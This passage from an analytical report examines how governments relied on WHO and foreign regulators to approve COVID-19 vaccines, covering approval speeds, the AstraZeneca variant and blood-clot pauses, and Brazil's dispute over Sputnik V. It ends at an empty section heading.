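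In ordinary times, reliance had been much slower. WHO runs a procedure for national regulators to register products it has prequalified, with a target of 90 days. By August 2022, the procedure had produced only 22 vaccine registrations from 120 submissions, according to *Working together to build effective & efficient regulatory systems* (Gaspar, 2022), a presentation by the director of WHO's regulation department. In February 2021, by contrast, 63 governments approved a single vaccine within a week. They too relied on WHO, so the difference must come largely from how urgently they treated the decision and how much help they received.

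After first clearing AstraZeneca's vaccine, governments also had to clear later changes to it. Eight plants made its active substance and twelve turned it into finished doses. Gaspar counted 2,061 clearances in 149 countries and territories by August 2022, an average of about 14 each. Sinopharm's vaccine, which came from a single site, needed 96 clearances in 96 countries. A regulator that had approved AstraZeneca's vaccine in three days might face another request a month later, for doses from a different factory or donor.

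### What the WHO study measured

The study ran from February 2021 to March 2022. WHO's regional offices chose contacts at the national regulators and collected documents and questionnaires from them, after testing the forms on the first 20 regulators. The approval dates came mainly from the COVAX Tracker, a database built during the pandemic to follow approvals and deliveries. Seven reviewers from WHO, other regulatory bodies, Japan's health ministry and a pharmaceutical association examined the documents.

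Ostad Ali Dehaghi and colleagues then tested whether approval time was related to a country's wealth or to the maturity of its regulator. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks the countries on two measures and calculates how closely the rankings agree. A value of 1 means the rankings match perfectly, and 0 means neither measure tends to rise with the other. The correlation with approval time was 0.36 for wealth and 0.51 for maturity. Approval therefore tended to take longer in richer countries and in those with more mature regulators, and the link with maturity was stronger.

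This does not mean that weak regulators did the job better. One reason is the way the study ranks approval times. The text describes the measure as a number of days, but the correlations use a scale with six steps:

1. The country required only an import permit.
2. It approved the vaccine after 2 days.
3. It approved the vaccine after 7 days.
4. It approved the vaccine after 15 days.
5. It had not approved the vaccine but accepted at least one expedited route.
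6. It had not approved the vaccine and accepted no expedited route.

On this scale, a country that issued an import permit on day 14 counts as faster than one whose regulator read WHO's report and authorized the vaccine on day 3. According to the study, most poorer countries were quick because they only had to process import permits. The researchers defined these permits as the bottom of the scale, so part of the correlation follows from that definition. The top step is just as awkward, since a government with a strong regulator and plenty of other vaccines could land there simply because it didn't need AstraZeneca's.

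Some strong regulators had also authorized the vaccine before the WHO listed it. Suphap and colleagues date Britain's authorization to 30 December 2020 and the European Union's to 29 January 2021. A ministry that approved it in three days in February was relying on weeks of other people's work that are not counted in its own time. Ostad Ali Dehaghi and colleagues give much the same explanation. They are less convincing when they attribute the short approval times to "well-structured best practices" as well as to the emergency. They correlate speed with wealth and maturity, but do not measure good practice or whether quick decisions were sound.

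The study has other weaknesses besides its researchers' ties to WHO. Regulators supplied some of the data about themselves. Some countries did not respond, which seems inconsistent with the statement that all 194 regulators took part. The analysis also leaves out vaccines that governments approved without a WHO listing, and those approvals might have shown how fast a country could move on its own or with a different reference reviewer.

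The most serious gap in the evidence for the listing's effect is the lack of a comparison. Every country in the count of 101 could use WHO's finding, so the count cannot show how long the same governments would have taken without it. An approval within those 15 days may not have depended on WHO. Canada authorized the vaccine on 26 February, 11 days after the listing, and Suphap and colleagues do not record reliance among the tools Canada used.

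### Latin America's 56 authorizations

In Latin America, some regulators relied on foreign reviews while others did their own, so the two approaches can be roughly compared. In *Regulatory reliance pathways during health emergencies*, van der Zee, Vreman and colleagues (2022) looked for every COVID-19 vaccine authorization in the region up to 16 April 2021. They searched news reports and government websites and, where possible, read the law or decree behind each decision. They then asked 11 regulators and three manufacturers to check the data, and received four replies.

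Researchers found 56 authorizations of ten vaccines in 18 countries. Regulators had used reliance for 25 of the authorizations and had not used it for 12. The researchers could not tell whether regulators had used it for the other 19.

Reliance made almost no difference to the length of a review. The median time from application to authorization was 16 days with reliance and 17 days without. Both were about 400 days shorter than the usual median of 420 days for a new drug in the region. Van der Zee and colleagues concluded that a country did not need reliance to authorize a vaccine quickly.

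Ostad Ali Dehaghi and colleagues cite the Latin American results as evidence that reliance and similar measures sped up approval. They give the shares of authorizations made with and without reliance, but not how long each kind took.

The researchers knew both the application and authorization dates for only 25 of the 56 authorizations, in 11 countries. They did not know the route for two of those 25, so the medians of 16 and 17 days rest on 23 cases. The middle half of all known review times spanned 14 days. With so few cases and so much variation, the comparison could easily miss a real difference of several days.

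The two groups of regulators also differed in strength. All 12 reviews without reliance came from five countries whose regulators had the top rating from the Pan American Health Organization, the health agency for the Americas, and served as references for their neighbours. The other 13 countries used reliance in every case where the route is known. They also issued 15 of the 19 authorizations with an unknown route, many of which probably involved reliance. So the study mainly compares strong regulators working alone with weaker ones using reliance. The weaker ones were just as fast, which is a point in favour of reliance. Nobody knows how long Honduras or Panama would have needed to review a new kind of vaccine alone.

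Before the pandemic, several of these governments could not have cleared a vaccine this way. *Regulatory reliance to approve new medicinal products* (Durán, Cañás and colleagues, 2021) examined the rules of 20 regulators in Latin America and the Caribbean, most of them in December 2019. Thirteen accepted another regulator's approval in some form, and seven, including those of Brazil, Chile and Honduras, did not. Ecuador accepted foreign approvals except those granted through an accelerated procedure. Read literally, that rule would have excluded the COVID-19 vaccines. In the Caribbean, 15 states shared a regulatory system that reviewed products for them, and each state then had 60 days to confirm the result.

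Governments therefore had to change their rules as well as get their staff to work faster. Brazil issued a regulation for emergency authorizations in December 2020, and Suphap and colleagues list the American, European, Japanese and Chinese regulators as its references. Legal work of this kind accounted for part of the speed in 2021, but review times don't include it.

### How much time reliance saved

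The near-tie in Latin America may understate the benefit of reliance, because a review can draw on foreign decisions without saying so. Van der Zee and colleagues call this informal reliance and think it may have sped up some of the supposedly independent reviews. The one clear pattern in their timeline is a cluster of authorizations for Pfizer's vaccine in mid-December 2020, shortly after Britain and the United States authorized it. A reviewer who knows that two respected regulators have found no fatal flaw can probably review the same file faster. But the cluster could also have formed because Pfizer applied to several countries at about the same time.

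A larger dataset suggests a bigger effect. *Regulatory agilities impacting review timelines for Pfizer/BioNTech's BNT162b2 mRNA COVID-19 vaccine* (Patel, Macdonald and colleagues, 2023) covers 73 national and regional approvals of the vaccine, 62 of which used reliance. Most of the researchers worked for Pfizer or BioNTech, and the data came from the companies' records. The median review took 13 days, compared with 450 days for Pfizer's products in normal times. In Latin America the median was 15 days, the same as the overall median in the independent study of the region.

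For each place, they calculated the percentage by which the review was shorter than usual. The reduction was about 11 percentage points larger where the regulator had used reliance, with a 95% interval of 7 to 15 points. For a regulator that usually takes 450 days, 11 points would be about seven weeks, far more than the single day in Latin America.

The two studies' results probably differ because their comparison groups contain different regulators. In Latin America, the regulators that worked alone were in a great hurry. Pfizer's worldwide data also include Australia, Canada, Japan and New Zealand, where the median review took 95.5 days. Patel and colleagues suggest that these countries were slower because they reviewed the vaccine independently. Some were also under less pressure; Australia, for example, had few infections at the time and could take longer over its review. When the researchers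 looked at Asia and Europe separately, they found no clear effect of reliance in either, and they describe the whole statistical analysis as exploratory.

Suphap and colleagues also found that reviews of Pfizer's vaccine under emergency authorization took 39.5 days on average, but 15.67 days when the regulator used reliance or recognition as well. These averages come from very few countries. The 39.5 days is the average of only two, the United States (21 days) and Japan (58 days), so comparing them with a handful of others gives only weak evidence of the effect of reliance.

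All of these review times start when the company applies, so they leave out the many regulators that never received an application, and reliance may have mattered most for them. In Pfizer's data, nine countries in Africa and the Middle East approved the vaccine based on the WHO listing alone, without an application. If they had required one, they would have had to wait until Pfizer had staff free to prepare it, and the company had little reason to put small markets first. Nobody has measured that wait, but for a small country it could easily have been longer than the review itself.

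Reliance may also have saved work even where it saved no time. A regulator had to pull staff away from other products to review a vaccine in 17 days, and van der Zee and colleagues think this probably delayed applications already in the queue. Geraci and colleagues report that regulators in Africa put renewals and changes to existing products ahead of applications for new drugs unrelated to COVID-19, so that supplies would not run out. They also describe the pace of the early pandemic as unsustainable. A regulator that spends 16 days on another body's assessment presumably needs fewer people than one that spends 17 days on the raw data. None of the studies counted staff hours or the patients who waited longer for other medicines, so the size of the saving is unknown.

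On this evidence, urgency explains most of the fall from more than a year to about two weeks. Reliance probably added little speed for regulators that could review a vaccine themselves and were determined to do it quickly. It mattered much more to countries that had no application or nobody qualified to review one, and those countries made up a large part of the 101.

### From approval to vaccination

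Gavi set two conditions for delivery besides national authorization. Every participant had to sign an agreement protecting the manufacturer against compensation claims, and the poorer countries also had to submit a vaccination plan for COVAX to check. COVAX expected to make a few early shipments in late February and most of the first deliveries in March. It placed orders as countries met all of the conditions, so a government that approved the vaccine within three days but was still negotiating its agreement in April gained nothing from the quick approval.

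Supply then fell short. In March 2021, WHO said that countries depending on the Serum Institute would face delays because of demand for vaccines in India. IndiaSpend, an Indian news site, reported that about 64 countries were waiting for COVAX doses. UN News reported that COVAX had reached more than 100 countries and economies by April, despite reduced supply in March and April. A country counted as reached once it received its first shipment, however few people that shipment could vaccinate.

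Even after doses arrived, distance, poor transport and a shortage of vaccination services slowed the rollout in many countries. Ostad Ali Dehaghi and colleagues report that most low- and middle-income countries approved vaccines faster than rich ones but vaccinated a smaller share of their people. The researchers also criticize donors who gave away doses that were almost unfit for use, or who chose the recipient countries themselves, regardless of whether those countries were ready.

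The value of a fast approval therefore depended on when the doses came. In a country at the front of the queue in late February, a regulator that took a month would have left people unprotected for weeks longer. Where the first doses arrived only in April or May, the regulator could have spent several more weeks on WHO's report without delaying any injections, provided that COVAX kept the country's place in the queue.

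## AstraZeneca after the listing: a new variant, blood clots and divided regulators

South Africa halted its rollout of the AstraZeneca vaccine on 7 February 2021, eight days before WHO listed the vaccine. A month later, European governments began suspending it because of a rare kind of blood clot. Many countries had just cleared the vaccine based on someone else's review, or were about to. They now had to decide whether that review was still valid for them, and the governments they usually looked to for guidance disagreed with each other.

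### A trial with 42 cases

South Africa's doses had arrived on 1 February, according to Medical Brief. By then B.1.351 (later named Beta), a variant first identified there, accounted for 80% to 90% of the country's infections. The new evidence came from a trial by Madhi, Baillie and colleagues, reported in *Efficacy of the ChAdOx1 nCoV-19 Covid-19 Vaccine against the B.1.351 Variant*. They had enrolled 2,026 adults without HIV between June and November 2020 and given about half of them the vaccine and the rest a placebo.

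In the main analysis, 19 of 750 vaccinated people developed mild or moderate COVID-19, compared with 23 of 717 in the placebo group. Estimated efficacy was 21.9%, with a 95% interval from −49.9% to 59.8%, where a negative figure means more illness among the vaccinated. The result was consistent with a vaccine that prevented more than half of cases or none. Against Beta alone, the estimate was 10.4% (−76.8% to 54.8%).

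Other evidence suggested that Beta was the cause. Antibodies from vaccinated participants neutralized the variant less well in the laboratory. CIDRAP's *AstraZeneca vaccine doesn't prevent B1351 COVID in early trial* reported that, before the variant spread, the same trial had found 75% efficacy after at least one dose, though the confidence interval was also very wide (8.7% to 95.5%).

The trial could not show whether the vaccine prevented severe illness, because participants were young (their median age was 30) and nobody in either group went to hospital. Participants also received their two doses only three to five weeks apart. Other data already suggested that a longer gap worked better, so the trial may have understated how well the vaccine could work.

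Salim Abdool Karim, co-chair of the South African government's COVID-19 advisory committee, explained the pause at a briefing the next day, according to WHO's *COVID-19 Virtual Press conference transcript* (2021). The committee did not want to vaccinate one or two million people and then find that the vaccine did not keep them out of hospital. It was considering giving the vaccine to about 100,000 people first and continuing the rollout if hospital admissions among them stayed below a set threshold.

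South Africa could be this cautious because it was able to start with another vaccine. It switched its first vaccinations to Johnson & Johnson's, which was still unlicensed, and Abdool Karim expected a delay of a few days at most. The review *SARS-CoV-2 variants and effectiveness of vaccines* gives that vaccine's efficacy against moderate to severe disease in South Africa as 52% after 14 days and 64% after 28, when Beta was common.

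### Why WHO went ahead

WHO's vaccine advisers met on 8 February and heard from the South African investigators. Two days later, WHO's *Interim recommendations for use of the AZD1222 vaccine against COVID-19* (2021) recommended the vaccine even in countries where variants were circulating. Trials in Britain, Brazil and South Africa had together found an efficacy of 63% against symptomatic disease. From 22 days after the first dose, 14 unvaccinated participants but no vaccinated ones had gone to hospital with COVID-19.

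Those trials included little evidence on severe illness from Beta. WHO acknowledged this, saying the indirect evidence was compatible with protection against severe illness but that researchers had yet to demonstrate it. Its inference was still reasonable, because a vaccine that does poorly against mild illness can still prevent deaths. Most countries in COVAX also had no second vaccine, as South Africa did. COVAX planned to distribute nearly 350 million doses of AstraZeneca's vaccine in the first half of the year and had only a small number of Pfizer's. For a country with nothing else, even a much weaker vaccine was probably worth giving to health workers and older people.

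WHO also told each country to weigh the benefits and risks locally, including how far the variants had spread. By then Beta had reached at least 30 other countries, including Kenya, Botswana, Mozambique and Bangladesh, according to Nakkazi. John Nkengasong, director of the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), the African Union's public health agency, urged countries to use the vaccine and pointed out that one or two reported cases did not make the variant dominant. He was right, but a country that sequenced few samples could not conclude from one or two cases that the variant was rare.

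WHO's *Recommendation for an EUL of COVID-19 Vaccine COVISHIELD submitted by SIIPL* (2021), the report behind its listing of the Serum Institute's version, classed the effect of new variants as missing information and asked the manufacturer to monitor it. South Africa had run its own trial and could decide for itself, but a health ministry in a neighbouring country without a trial had to choose between WHO's advice and South Africa's example.

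### A risk estimate that kept rising

Denmark stopped using the vaccine on 11 March, at first for 14 days, after reports of severe blood clots following vaccination, including one death. The Danish Health Authority acknowledged in *Vaccination with the COVID-19 vaccine from AstraZeneca is put on hold* (2021) that it was too early to establish a link. By 19 March, eleven European states had suspended the vaccine, including Germany, France, Italy and Spain, according to Africa CDC (2021). Britain, Poland and the Czech Republic continued to use it.

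Blood clots are common, and the European Medicines Agency's *COVID-19 Vaccine AstraZeneca* (2021) counted 469 reports of them among vaccinated people, fewer than it would have expected without any vaccine. The reviewers were worried about an unusual combination: clots, often in the veins of the brain, in people who also had few platelets, the blood cells that help clots form. Doctors would normally expect a patient with few platelets to bleed. WHO's vaccine safety committee (2021) noted 18 cases of clots in the brain's veins among more than 20 million vaccinations in Europe. It considered a causal link unproven and found that the vaccine's benefits still outweighed its risks.

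The estimated risk then rose quickly. In March, British officials knew of five cases of brain clots with low platelets, fewer than one per million people vaccinated, according to Powys Teaching Health Board's *UK regulator confirms that people should continue to receive the AstraZeneca COVID-19*. By 31 March, Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, had 79 reports and 19 deaths after 20.2 million doses, or about four cases per million. Specialist Pharmacy Service's *MHRA provides updated information on cases of blood clots with concurrent thrombocytopenia* (2021) reported 100 cases five days later, or 4.9 per million, of which 22% were fatal. Later in April, the EMA estimated one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, about twice the British rate.

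Part of the increase arose because the later British counts also included clots in other major veins. But brain clots alone rose from five to 44 by the end of March, as doctors learned what to look for and more people received the vaccine. A ministry that based its decision on the mid-March figures would have underestimated the risk severalfold, even though the regulators had honestly reported what they knew.

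### The same clots, different decisions

On 7 April, EMA concluded that the clots should be listed as a very rare side effect and that the vaccine's benefits still outweighed its risks (Axios, *EU regulator finds "possible" link between AstraZeneca vaccine and rare blood clots*, 2021). The MHRA reached a similar conclusion the same day. Neither regulator set an age limit, but Britain's separate vaccination committee advised offering people aged 18 to 29 a different vaccine and later extended the advice to everyone under 40. WHO's safety committee, also meeting on 7 April, called a causal link "plausible" but not confirmed and noted the low number of cases among almost 200 million people vaccinated (WHO, 2021).

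A week later Denmark dropped the vaccine from its programme. The Danish Health Authority's *Denmark continues its vaccine rollout without the COVID-19 vaccine from AstraZeneca* (2021) cited Danish and Norwegian registry studies that had found more brain clots than expected. The authority still agreed with the EMA that the vaccine's benefits generally outweighed its risks, and the vaccine remained approved. The authority's director, Søren Brostrøm, said that in a violent new outbreak he "would not hesitate to use the vaccine".

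These positions are easier to reconcile when the benefits are broken down by age and infection rate, as *Weighing up the potential benefits and harms of the Astra-Zeneca COVID-19 vaccine* (2021) did with British data. The figures below are per 100,000 people, with the benefits counted over 16 weeks.

| Age | Serious harms from the vaccine | Intensive-care admissions prevented, infections as in Britain in February 2021 | Intensive-care admissions prevented, infections as at Britain's second peak |
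|---|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 6.9 |
| 30–39 | 0.8 | 8.0 | 24.9 |
| 40–49 | 0.5 | 16.7 | 51.5 |
| 50–59 | 0.4 | 31.0 | 95.6 |
| 60–69 | 0.2 | 41.3 | 127.7 |

For people in their sixties, the vaccine was worth having in either situation. For people in their twenties, the benefit was only twice the harm at February's infection rate. If the benefit falls in proportion to infections, it would equal the harm at about half that rate. Denmark had its epidemic under control, was well on the way to vaccinating its older people and had vaccines from Pfizer and Moderna. The people still waiting were mostly those with the least to gain, and they would soon be offered another vaccine. The Copenhagen Post's *Denmark first country in the world to completely axe AstraZeneca vaccine* put the delay from dropping the vaccine at about three weeks.

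On 23 April, EMA published a similar analysis, *AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine*. It covered three monthly infection rates, from 55 to 886 per 100,000 people, and found that the vaccine's benefits grew with both age and infections. EMA left each government to decide how to use the vaccine, based on the state of its epidemic and its supply of other vaccines. A country relying on European reviews could therefore use EMA's estimate of the clotting risk, but copying Denmark's decision made sense only if its infection rate and supply of other vaccines matched Denmark's.

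### Congo, Malawi and the countries that carried on

The Democratic Republic of Congo received 1.7 million doses from COVAX on 2 March and planned to start vaccinating on 15 March. On 12 March it postponed the start, citing the European suspensions, according to SowetanLIVE's *Congo delays AstraZeneca coronavirus vaccine rollout* (2021). A WHO spokeswoman said there was no reason not to use the vaccine. A month later, after EMA's verdict, a government task force decided that the doses in the country posed no risk (Reuters, 2021), and vaccination began on 19 April.

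By the following Saturday, the campaign had reached 1,265 people in a country of more than 85 million, according to The African Mirror. The doses were due to expire on 24 June, so Congo gave up 1.3 million of them. Angola collected almost half a million, and SABC News' *Congo starts re-deployment of expiring COVID-19 vaccines to other African countries* named Ghana, Togo, Madagascar and the Central African Republic as other recipients.

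The pause used up 35 of the 101 days between the planned start and the expiry date, but it was probably not the main reason Congo could not use its doses. Giving all 1.7 million in 101 days would have required almost 17,000 vaccinations a day, and the country gave about 1,300 in its first six days. A UNICEF adviser quoted by Dontoh (2021), in *UNICEF to Take 1.3 Million Covid Shots From Congo Over Planning*, blamed poor access in many countries on a lack of shipment plans and too few vaccination sites, and said the vaccine's short shelf life had made it necessary to reallocate doses. The pause may also have made people more reluctant to get vaccinated, but the slow start is not enough to separate its effect from that of the news from Europe.

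Some of Malawi's AstraZeneca doses expired while the country was still vaccinating. A batch of 102,000 arrived from the African Union on 26 March and expired 18 days later. Malawi had used about 80% of it by then and destroyed the remaining 19,610 doses in May, according to DispatchLIVE's *Malawi destroys nearly 20,000 expired Covid-19 shots* (2021). At that pace, it would have needed four or five more days to finish the batch. Africanews' *Malawi burns 17,000 expired AstraZeneca vaccines* (2021) reported that the health minister blamed the short shelf life and "propaganda against the AstraZeneca vaccine". A shopkeeper quoted by MyJoyOnline had heard many stories of blood clots and asked why Malawians were getting the same vaccine.

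Malawi also received conflicting advice about the expired doses. In late April, Nkengasong said further analysis had shown that they were usable until 13 July. WHO at first asked countries to keep such doses while it investigated, then recommended destroying them. South Sudan had set aside 59,000 doses. A ministry without a laboratory that could test the vaccine's potency had little choice but to wait for one of the two bodies to change its advice.

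Other countries kept using the vaccine. Health Policy Watch (2021) reported that by 12 April Nigeria had given over a million vaccine doses and Ghana nearly 700,000. India, which had its own regulator and manufacturer, had given more than 27 million doses of the Serum Institute's version by the time WHO's safety committee met in March.

### What a relying country could judge for itself

No country in Congo's position could have measured the clotting risk. Congo had not yet vaccinated anyone, so its task force must have depended on foreign data. Even if it had given all 1.7 million doses to different people, rates of 4 to 10 per million imply only 7 to 17 cases. A hospital needs a brain scan and a platelet count to recognize a case, and someone then has to report it. WHO had already expressed concern, in its report on the Serum Institute's version, about how some poorer countries would collect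 reports of side effects, and noted that the planned safety studies hardly covered such countries. An absence of reported clots in Africa would therefore have been weak evidence that the vaccine was safer there.

The benefits, however, depended on local infections, on who would get the first doses and on when another vaccine might arrive. Governments knew more about these than EMA did, but not always enough to judge the benefits well. Congo, for example, had recorded only 745 COVID-19 deaths by mid-April. If that count was accurate, the vaccine would have brought less benefit there than in Europe, but Congo did little testing and was probably missing many deaths. Its population was also much younger than Europe's, which reduced the average benefit, although this mattered less if the first doses went to health workers and older people.

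The pauses therefore affected countries differently. South Africa expected to lose a few days and Denmark about three weeks, and both had other vaccines to give in the meantime. Congo lost five weeks while its doses sat in storage. Nobody has shown how many deaths that delay caused, and other countries could still use most of the doses Congo gave up.

Congo could also have started vaccinating sooner. By 19 March, WHO's safety committee had found that the vaccine's benefits still outweighed its risks, but the first Congolese received a dose a month later. Congo had received its doses through a scheme that depended on WHO's judgement, but after the clot reports it gave more weight to the European governments that had stopped using the vaccine.

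## Sputnik V: more than 60 approvals without a WHO listing

On 11 August 2020 Russia authorized Sputnik V, the first COVID-19 vaccine that any country had authorized for mass use, before its large trial had produced any results. By late April 2021, 61 countries had approved the vaccine, but WHO had not listed it and neither EMA nor the American regulator had authorized it. Hungary, an EU member, had cleared it through a national emergency procedure, but almost all the other approvals came from regulators that WHO did not class as stringent. Governments that wanted to rely on another regulator's full review had little available except Russia's, which Russia had not published.

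### The trial behind the vaccine

The Gamaleya Institute, part of Russia's health ministry, developed Sputnik V, and the Russian Direct Investment Fund, a state fund, sold it abroad. *Recent Update of COVID-19 Vaccines* states that Gamaleya's early trials enrolled 76 volunteers. *The Coming of Age of Nucleic Acid Vaccines during COVID-19* states that buyers reportedly ordered a billion doses within days of the Russian approval, almost a month before Gamaleya published the early results.

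Interim results from the large trial appeared in The Lancet in February 2021. According to *A Comprehensive Review about the Molecular Structure of Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome*, 16 of 14,964 vaccinated people and 62 of 4,902 people given a placebo developed COVID-19, an efficacy of 91.6%. That was nearly as high as the efficacy reported for Pfizer's vaccine.

Some critics thought they saw duplicated results and repeating patterns in the paper on the early trials. Brazil's regulator, Anvisa, objected in *Parecer Técnico sobre a Vacina Sputnik V* that the large trial had no fixed rule for which symptoms should lead to a test, or how soon staff should take the sample. The trial could therefore have missed cases. This might not have changed the efficacy figure much if staff missed cases equally often in both groups, as one would expect in a trial where nobody knew who had received the vaccine.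 But Anvisa could not check this because it never received the trial's database.

### Brazil's search for a review to rely on

In March 2021 Brazil passed a law that let state governments import vaccines Anvisa had not assessed, provided that one of several named foreign regulators, including Russia's, had approved them. The state had to submit the foreign regulator's assessment report, and Anvisa then had seven working days to check whether the report showed that the vaccine met international standards. Without a report, Anvisa had up to 30 days.

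Ten states asked for 29.6 million doses, and none of them supplied the Russian report. *Voto nº 120/2021/SEI/DIRE5/ANVISA* (Campos, 2021), the opinion of the Anvisa director in charge of the requests, describes how the agency looked for a substitute. It asked the regulators that had approved the vaccine for their assessments and found no report on any of their websites. The Russian authorities gave no useful answer. Mexico and Angola refused, citing confidentiality, and the Philippines indicated it had authorized the vaccine without writing a report. India would not meet on the dates Anvisa proposed, but said its experts had examined the trial data and results from 1,600 participants in India.

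Argentina was the only country to send a document. It summarized a visit to Moscow, contained no opinion on the vaccine, and covered a different factory from the ones that would supply Brazil. Anvisa concluded that it already knew much more about Sputnik V than Argentina's regulator did.

Anvisa also sent inspectors to the two Russian factories that would make Brazil's doses. They could not enter Gamaleya, which tested the quality of the finished vaccine, because the investment fund said there was no time to arrange permits. At the plant in Ufa, according to Anvisa's *Solicitação de Autorização Excepcional e Temporária para Importação* (2021), they found faults that threatened the vaccine's sterility and needed immediate correction. They also found active ingredient from a supplier that Russia had not yet authorized, and the finished vaccine's batch numbers did not show which supplier's ingredient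 it contained. Russian inspectors had passed the same plant without comment on 26 March, less than four weeks earlier.

### A carrier virus that could multiply

Sputnik V uses two adenoviruses, from a family of viruses that often cause colds, to carry a coronavirus gene into the body. The first dose contains type 26, and the second, given three weeks later, contains type 5. Developers of such vaccines remove the genes that the virus needs to copy itself, so the factory grows it in cells that supply the missing function. The virus can occasionally regain its ability to multiply by exchanging genetic material with those cells.

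Anvisa's reviewers reported such replicating virus in every batch of the second-dose component for which they had data. The manufacturer did not test the first-dose component for it. The manufacturer's specification allowed up to 1,000 replicating viruses in a dose of 100 billion particles. American guidance on gene therapies allows one per 30 billion particles, or about three in a dose of that size, so the Russian limit was about 300 times higher.

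The batches may have contained far fewer replicating viruses than the limit allowed, and Anvisa could not identify anyone they had harmed. It objected that nobody had studied how long the virus would survive in the body, which organs it would reach, or whether vaccinated people could pass it on. The danger was probably greatest for people with weak immune systems, whom health services would normally want to vaccinate early.

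All five Anvisa directors voted on 26 April to refuse the requests. Some of their arguments were weak. Campos, for example, pointed out that infections had stayed high in Hungary and Serbia despite fast vaccination with Russian and Chinese vaccines, but that could have had many other causes. The missing report and the faults at Ufa were better reasons. Suzie Marie Gomes, who ran Anvisa's safety monitoring, told the board that "the absence of data is also information" (Vilela, 2021, *Brazil drug regulator rejects import and use of Sputnik V*). Missing data do not show that a vaccine is harmful, but they count against it when the developer has had months to supply them.

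### The developer's denial and the political pressure

The investment fund replied that nobody had ever found replicating virus in any batch and that Anvisa had not tested any samples. Meyer (2021) reported in *Sputnik V backers sue Brazilian health watchdog over criticism of Russian jab* that the fund also announced defamation proceedings against the agency. Anvisa answered that its finding came from the developer's own data, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Brazil Spat Erupts Over Sputnik Vaccine Snub*.

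The fund was right that Anvisa had not tested any samples, but regulators usually judge a manufacturer's test results without repeating the tests. Still, Anvisa had made an alarming public claim based only on its reading of the manufacturer's documents. Testing the doses in an independent laboratory would have been the obvious way to settle the dispute.

The fund also called the refusal political. According to the fund, a US health department report said that an American health attaché had persuaded Brazil to reject the Russian vaccine (DW's *Brazil regulator rejects Russia's Sputnik vaccine* (2021)). If so, the effect did not last, because Brazil's health ministry agreed in March 2021 to buy 10 million doses, as the Brazilian news site Brasil de Fato reported. Anvisa had also cleared Sinovac's Chinese vaccine, which would be surprising if the regulator were taking orders from Washington.

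Pressure to approve the vaccine was at least as strong within Brazil. The country had recorded almost 400,000 COVID-19 deaths, and only about 6% of its people had received a vaccine. According to The Brazilian Report (2021), Bahia, one of the ten states, had already taken Anvisa to court in January, when Gamaleya had supplied less than a tenth of the paperwork that accompanied the Sinovac and AstraZeneca vaccines. In April the governor of Ceará said he would go to the Supreme Court too. A scientific committee advising the northeastern states had endorsed the vaccine after reviewing published data, and said in Consórcio Nordeste (2021) that the refusal had surprised it. Anvisa's *Ata da Reunião Extraordinária Pública nº 7* (2021) records that one speaker at the April meeting called the agency "squeezed" by the legal deadline and quoted a text that barred it from using missing documents as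 a reason not to examine a request.

### Counting approvals

The governor of Ceará argued that about 60 countries already used Sputnik V. The developer similarly said it had given Anvisa far more information than it had needed for approval in 61 countries (The Brazilian Report). If so, the other regulators had approved the vaccine with less information than Anvisa had, which makes their approvals weaker evidence.

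The strength of 61 approvals as evidence depends on how many regulators examined the vaccine themselves. As an invented example, suppose that a new vaccine is equally likely to be sound or unsound, and that a competent review approves 90% of sound vaccines and 30% of unsound ones. An approval is then three times as likely if the vaccine is sound, so it raises the odds that the vaccine is sound from even to 3 to 1. A second approval from a reviewer who works independently triples the odds again, to 9 to 1. An approval from a government that copies the first reviewer adds no evidence, because that government would have approved whatever the reviewer approved. A refusal is seven times as likely if the vaccine is unsound (70% against 10%), so it divides the odds by seven.

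| Decisions | Odds that the vaccine is sound | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One review approves | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| Three separate reviews approve | 27 to 1 | 96% |
| One review approves and 60 governments copy it | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| One review approves, 60 governments copy it and one separate review refuses | 3 to 7 | 30% |

With these numbers, one refusal based on a separate review outweighs 61 approvals that all trace to one source. The real approvals of Sputnik V were not all copies, since India had its own data and some other regulators may have done more work than they would show Anvisa. But even regulators that worked separately mostly had to depend on the same Russian trial, so any error in it would have misled all who relied on it. The developer's count also left out every regulator that had rejected the vaccine.

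The approvals could have produced better evidence if the countries had used the vaccine and recorded side effects. Brazilian embassies found that 23 of the approving countries had not begun using it. Of the more than 440,000 reports of vaccine side effects in WHO's worldwide database, only 367 were for Sputnik V. Argentina, which had given 1.45 million doses by mid-March, published its figures. They showed about 1,640 reports per 100,000 doses, compared with 340 for AstraZeneca's vaccine. Anvisa said it would need the ages and illnesses of the people vaccinated to interpret the difference. Health workers, for instance, may report side effects more readily than other people.

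Slovakia's regulator questioned whether the countries had approved the same product. It said that 80% of the information it needed from Gamaleya was missing, and that the doses Slovakia had received differed from those in the Lancet study and from the version EMA was examining. It reportedly told a Slovak newspaper that the vaccines used in more than 40 countries under the name Sputnik V had only the name in common. If the regulator was right, good results with one country's batches were weak evidence about another country's. The investment fund accused the regulator of sabotage and demanded the doses back. Slovakia began using them in June, after a laboratory in Hungary had tested them.

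### The conditional import in June

Bahia and Maranhão finally sent Anvisa the Russian assessment report on 21 May. According to Campos (2021) in *Voto nº 163/2021/SEI/DIRE5/ANVISA*, Russia's health ministry stated in the report that two laboratories had found no replicating virus. The permitted limit for replicating virus had fallen from 1,000 per dose to 50, still about 15 times the American figure for gene therapies. The ministry claimed that its limits followed American recommendations, but Anvisa's staff could not find any.

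On 4 June the board voted 4 to 1 to let six northeastern states import the vaccine. At the same meeting, it allowed limited imports of the Indian vaccine Covaxin. The states could import enough Sputnik V for 1% of their people, or 928,000 doses according to Congresso em Foco. Anvisa's staff had proposed conditions for the imports in a new version of *Parecer Técnico sobre a Vacina Sputnik V*. The doses had to come from the plants Anvisa had inspected, and a Brazilian laboratory had to confirm that each batch contained no replicating virus. The states had to study how well the vaccine worked and not give it to pregnant women, people with HIV and some other groups. They also had to tell the public that Anvisa had not assessed the vaccine's quality, efficacy or safety.

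The developer promptly announced that Brazil was the 67th country to authorize Sputnik V, according to Arab News' *Brazil’s Anvisa approves Russian Sputnik V vaccine, with conditions* (2021).

Valor Econômico's *Após ministério, governadores admitem desistir de vacina russa Sputnik V* (2021) reported that by the end of July the health ministry had decided to cancel its contract and the northeastern governors were considering doing the same. The April refusal had probably deprived Brazil of far fewer doses than the 29.6 million the states had requested. *The Fast Approval and Slow Rollout of Sputnik V* notes that many buyers received only a small fraction of their orders. Paraguay, for example, had bought a million doses and received 24,000 by late April.

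### South Africa, WHO and the vaccine's later record

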